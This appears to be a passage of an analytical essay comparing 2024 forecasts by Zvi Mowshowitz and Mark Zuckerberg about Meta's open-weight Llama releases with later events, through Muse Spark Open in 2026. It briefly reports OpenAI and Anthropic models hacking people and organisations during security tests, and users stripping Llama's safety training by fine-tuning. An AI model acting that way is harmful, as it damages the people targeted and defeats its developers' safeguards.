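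In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, the kind of written policy Patel had asked Zuckerberg for. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, according to the trade press report *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model.

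Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* bases its thresholds for critical risk on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the listed threats. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy found it unclear how to interpret "uniquely" and criticised Meta for considering only deliberate misuse.

Mowshowitz, who reviewed the framework the week it came out, thought the wording would let Meta disregard any danger that another model already posed. Meta could then cite a risk in a competitor's closed model as a reason to publish an open one with the same abilities, even though only the competitor could still restrict access to its model. He also objected that Meta would count only threats that somebody could carry out at the time. An obstacle that stops an attacker on the day of a release may be gone a year later, when the model is still in circulation.

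Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by a passage in which Meta recognised that it had to evaluate models for the way it planned to release them, which would usually mean with open weights. He still wanted Meta to account for fine-tuning, people removing the safeguards, and tools that didn't exist yet.

Meta's second version partly did this. Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta typically assesses a model before applying safety measures, which is the basic condition Mowshowitz set in 2024. The evaluations must also consider how people could enhance the model's abilities. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat, so it can no longer dismiss a danger just because another model poses it too. But "typically" allows exceptions, and a model without safety training may still be less dangerous than one that somebody has trained to do harm.

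OpenAI tested for that possibility before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could at biological and hacking tasks. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. This is close to the test Mowshowitz had wanted from Meta a year earlier, though OpenAI could only try the tools and training methods available in 2025.

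## The record: both men's forecasts against later events

Mowshowitz based his confidence in the 405B model on what people already knew about other 4-level models, not on Meta's tests. He put numbers on that confidence in April, while Meta was still training the model, and again at its release.

### How safe Mowshowitz expected the models to be

He thought the two April models added almost nothing to existential risk. For the coming 400B model he gave two estimates, both limited to direct harm. He thought releasing it would be more than 99% but less than 99.9% safe compared with a world in which nobody ever published the weights of a 4-level model, and more than 99.9% safe compared with one in which other companies made the open releases he expected.

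The second figure is higher because it measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Suppose an open 4-level model brings a 0.5% chance of serious harm, and there is a 90% chance that another company will publish a similar one anyway. Meta's release then adds only a tenth of that risk, or 0.05%, which makes it 99.95% safe. These inputs are invented, but the results fall within Mowshowitz's ranges. Every other developer can make the same calculation, so each release looks almost harmless while the public still faces most of the 0.5%. Mowshowitz gave both figures, and he later raised this problem with Meta's safety framework.

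In July Mowshowitz called the 405B "99%+" likely to be "safe enough". This claim is looser than his April ones, since a model can be safe enough and still do some damage. He expected spam, phishing and low-quality content, much of it aimed at Facebook and Instagram, though he doubted that spammers would pay to run the 405B when a smaller model would do.

He was less sure about Llama 4, which he had named since Llama 2 as the release that concerned him. In April 2024 he thought it would "probably" be fine too, but added that he noticed his lack of confidence.

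### Misuse of Llama 3

In the exchange Mowshowitz quoted, Jeffrey Ladish, the researcher who had raised the removal of Llama's safety training, also forecast that the 405B might be the first open model attackers would prefer. He reasoned that it came close to GPT-4, that attackers could fine-tune it for anything, and that Meta could not cut them off. Most real attacks he had seen with language models used GPT-4, because attackers want the best model they can get.

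At least one group chose Llama for something like this reason. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs fake news sites, was generating articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3. The network ran the models itself instead of relying on Western AI companies, which could have cut it off. This is the sort of everyday harm Mowshowitz had predicted. Llama probably added little harm here, because other open models can also write fake news.

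Known cases can't show how much misuse there has been, because Meta doesn't see what people do with their own copies and a well-written phishing email carries no sign of which model produced it. Even if Llama 3 has caused no serious harm, that would do little to confirm Mowshowitz's estimate of a 99% chance that it wouldn't. Someone who had put that chance at 90% would also have expected no serious harm, so the outcome would favour his estimate over theirs by only 1.1 to 1.

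Mowshowitz also never specified what would have proved him wrong. Someone arguing with Ladish offered to bet on how harmful the worst known use of Llama 3 would be by a fixed date. Mowshowitz thought Ladish should get favourable odds, because a few rare cases cause most of the harm. If the two had agreed on terms, Mowshowitz's own forecast would have been much easier to check.

### What China gained

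Mowshowitz expected people to use the 405B mainly for training other models, and feared its largest effect would be to help America's rivals catch up. In April he had named Chinese companies as the obvious winners, since they could use a 400B model to help train better ones.

In the best-known military case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Llama 3 never came in that size, so they must have used an earlier generation. Meta's licence forbids military use but did not stop them, and Mowshowitz had expected that such terms would not prevent misuse.

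DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did build on Llama 3. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Two of these were built from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. This fits Mowshowitz's guess that most people would fine-tune the smaller Llama models. But DeepSeek used its own model to train Llama models, whereas he had feared that Llama would be used to train Chinese ones. DeepSeek also published the resulting models, so American developers could use them too.

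Chinese companies may also have trained on the outputs of better models than the 405B. A company can distil a closed model by sending it many requests and training on the answers. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation and that the Trump administration promised to crack down on the practice. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

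If the accusations are right, Chinese developers had a way to catch up without open weights. This weakens Mowshowitz's argument but doesn't refute it. Anthropic can close a suspicious account and limit what its model reveals, whereas anyone with the 405B could generate as much training data as their computing power allowed. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they used it for this, or can observe what would have happened if Meta had kept the model private. Help to rivals could still have been the release's largest harm, if only because the other harms were so small.

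### Llama 4 and Zuckerberg's forecasts

Two forecasts in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter are easier to check. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, and he thought most developers would begin to use mainly open models with the 3.1 release. He admitted to Cheung that he had been wrong before about open models becoming the standard, and Mowshowitz "strongly" predicted that he was wrong again.

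Zuckerberg had some grounds for optimism. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* shows that the model ranked second of the 67 models tracked when it came out. It scored 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores support Mowshowitz's view that the 405B was weaker than Claude, which Meta's human judges had not supported, but not his view that it was weaker than GPT-4o.

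Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion. Mowshowitz reviewed them in *llama does not look good 4 anything* (2025) and called the reaction the most negative he had seen to any model release. Maverick scored 4.38% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and zero on the second. On LiveBench, a general benchmark, it finished just behind the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had improved with R1.

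Maverick's best result was second place on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. But Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) pointed out that Meta had entered an experimental chat version different from the model it released. Mowshowitz doubted that Meta had deliberately trained on test questions, but he stopped trusting its claims about its models. He also thought Meta was trying to copy DeepSeek and doing it badly, nine months after he had worried that the 405B might help China catch up.

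Zuckerberg's first forecast therefore failed within a year. His second, that most developers would rely on open models, did no better in the United States. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described the US market as increasingly dominated by companies with closed models, though this is a reporter's description and not a count of developers.

He was closer to right about open models in general than about Llama. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that by October 2026 more than 20 Chinese open-weights models would have ranked above the best Western one if two American companies had not just announced new models. Open models had become very good, but they had not given America the lead that Zuckerberg's letter promised.

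Llama 4's failure also left Mowshowitz's worry about it untested. He had worried because he expected it to be much more capable than Llama 3. Maverick, with 17 billion active parameters and 22 trillion training tokens, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a seventeenth of what Meta used to train the 405B. Meta had still not released Behemoth, a much larger model. Mowshowitz presumed that the main protection against dangerous uses of Llama 4 was that the models weren't capable enough to cause new trouble.

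A safe release of the 405B gives almost no evidence about what would happen if somebody published the stronger models he was warning about. By December 2026 Epoch AI ranked the 405B 169th of 248. It solved 8% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while the best model solved 93%.

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) gives direct evidence that newer models can do damage. It describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked people and organisations during security tests. OpenAI then said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. This supports Mowshowitz's point about keeping the option to withdraw a model, since OpenAI could not have restricted Astra this way after publishing its weights. The hacks also show that closed models can cause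 harm before release.

### Did Meta keep releasing until stopped?

Mowshowitz had predicted that it would. Meta later published Llama 4, but by July 2025 Zuckerberg was already sounding more cautious. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first of a new family of models. Meta kept the model's weights private, though no government had forced it to. Mowshowitz's forecast was wrong on this point, and his hope that the 2024 letter was partly talk was closer to the truth.

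By 2026 Meta had business reasons to keep its best model closed for a while, so withholding Muse Spark doesn't show that Meta thought it was too dangerous to publish. The company was offering models to outside developers and trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg had told Patel that giving a model away would be harder to justify if the model became the product. Nolan (2025) also made the commercial argument, noting that rivals can copy or adapt an open model and so reduce its owner's advantage.

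The policy changed again on August 10, 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weights models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. Meta also announced plans to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan reported. The same day, Zuckerberg published his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which promised to resume releasing "some" open models.

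### The essay and the 2024 letter

The letter treated AI much like Linux, but the essay is about superintelligence, and Zuckerberg now takes seriously the possibility that an AI system could improve itself until it had more power than everyone else combined. In 2024, Mowshowitz explained the defense of open weights by saying that its defenders expect AI to remain a tool. That explanation no longer fits Zuckerberg very well, because he expects far more from AI than he used to and still wants to distribute it widely.

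His reason is that many competing AI systems, each working for different people, would keep one another in check. This extends the letter's argument about large institutions and bad actors. But in Meta's essay, Zuckerberg also writes that defenders will have more computing power and "in some cases" more advanced models, a concession absent from the letter. He wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models so that it can secure important systems before the public release. For a time, this would give the government the kind of lead that Mowshowitz had said defenders need.

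Zuckerberg also cites a new example in his favour, saying that Hugging Face used widely available open models to fix weaknesses while dealing with a security incident. One case from an interested party is limited evidence, but Mowshowitz tended to overlook this kind of benefit to smaller defenders.

The essay is much weaker on biological weapons. Zuckerberg admits that there is little history to go on, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples appear. That is reasonable for a model Meta runs on its own servers, but if the first harmful example involves a published model, a change of strategy will only affect the next one. Platformer similarly criticizes Zuckerberg for never explaining how he would deal with an engineered pandemic or any other disaster that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes.

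He now gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This partly meets Patel's request for an advance commitment. But the essay doesn't name the criteria, so an outsider can't tell from it which abilities would lead the board to refuse a release.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta carried out its plan on October 15 by publishing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is the model promised in August. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta built it for programming and long agentic tasks. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. Mowshowitz warned in April 2024 that controlling the use of powerful open models might mean monitoring personal computers, and Meta now advertises that this one can be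 run at home.

Lambert considered Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin and estimated that it and its American competitor had cut the gap to China's best open models roughly in half. It was therefore still behind models that anyone could already download, so Meta may have added very little risk by the second of Mowshowitz's 2024 baselines. The risk is greater when measured against the first baseline, a world with no such open models, and it has grown as the models have become more capable.

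Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework and went through additional safety training because its weights would be public. Users can try to remove the safety training with further training, as they did with Llama 3, and Meta supplied software for further training on the day of the release. Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it said would follow "soon".
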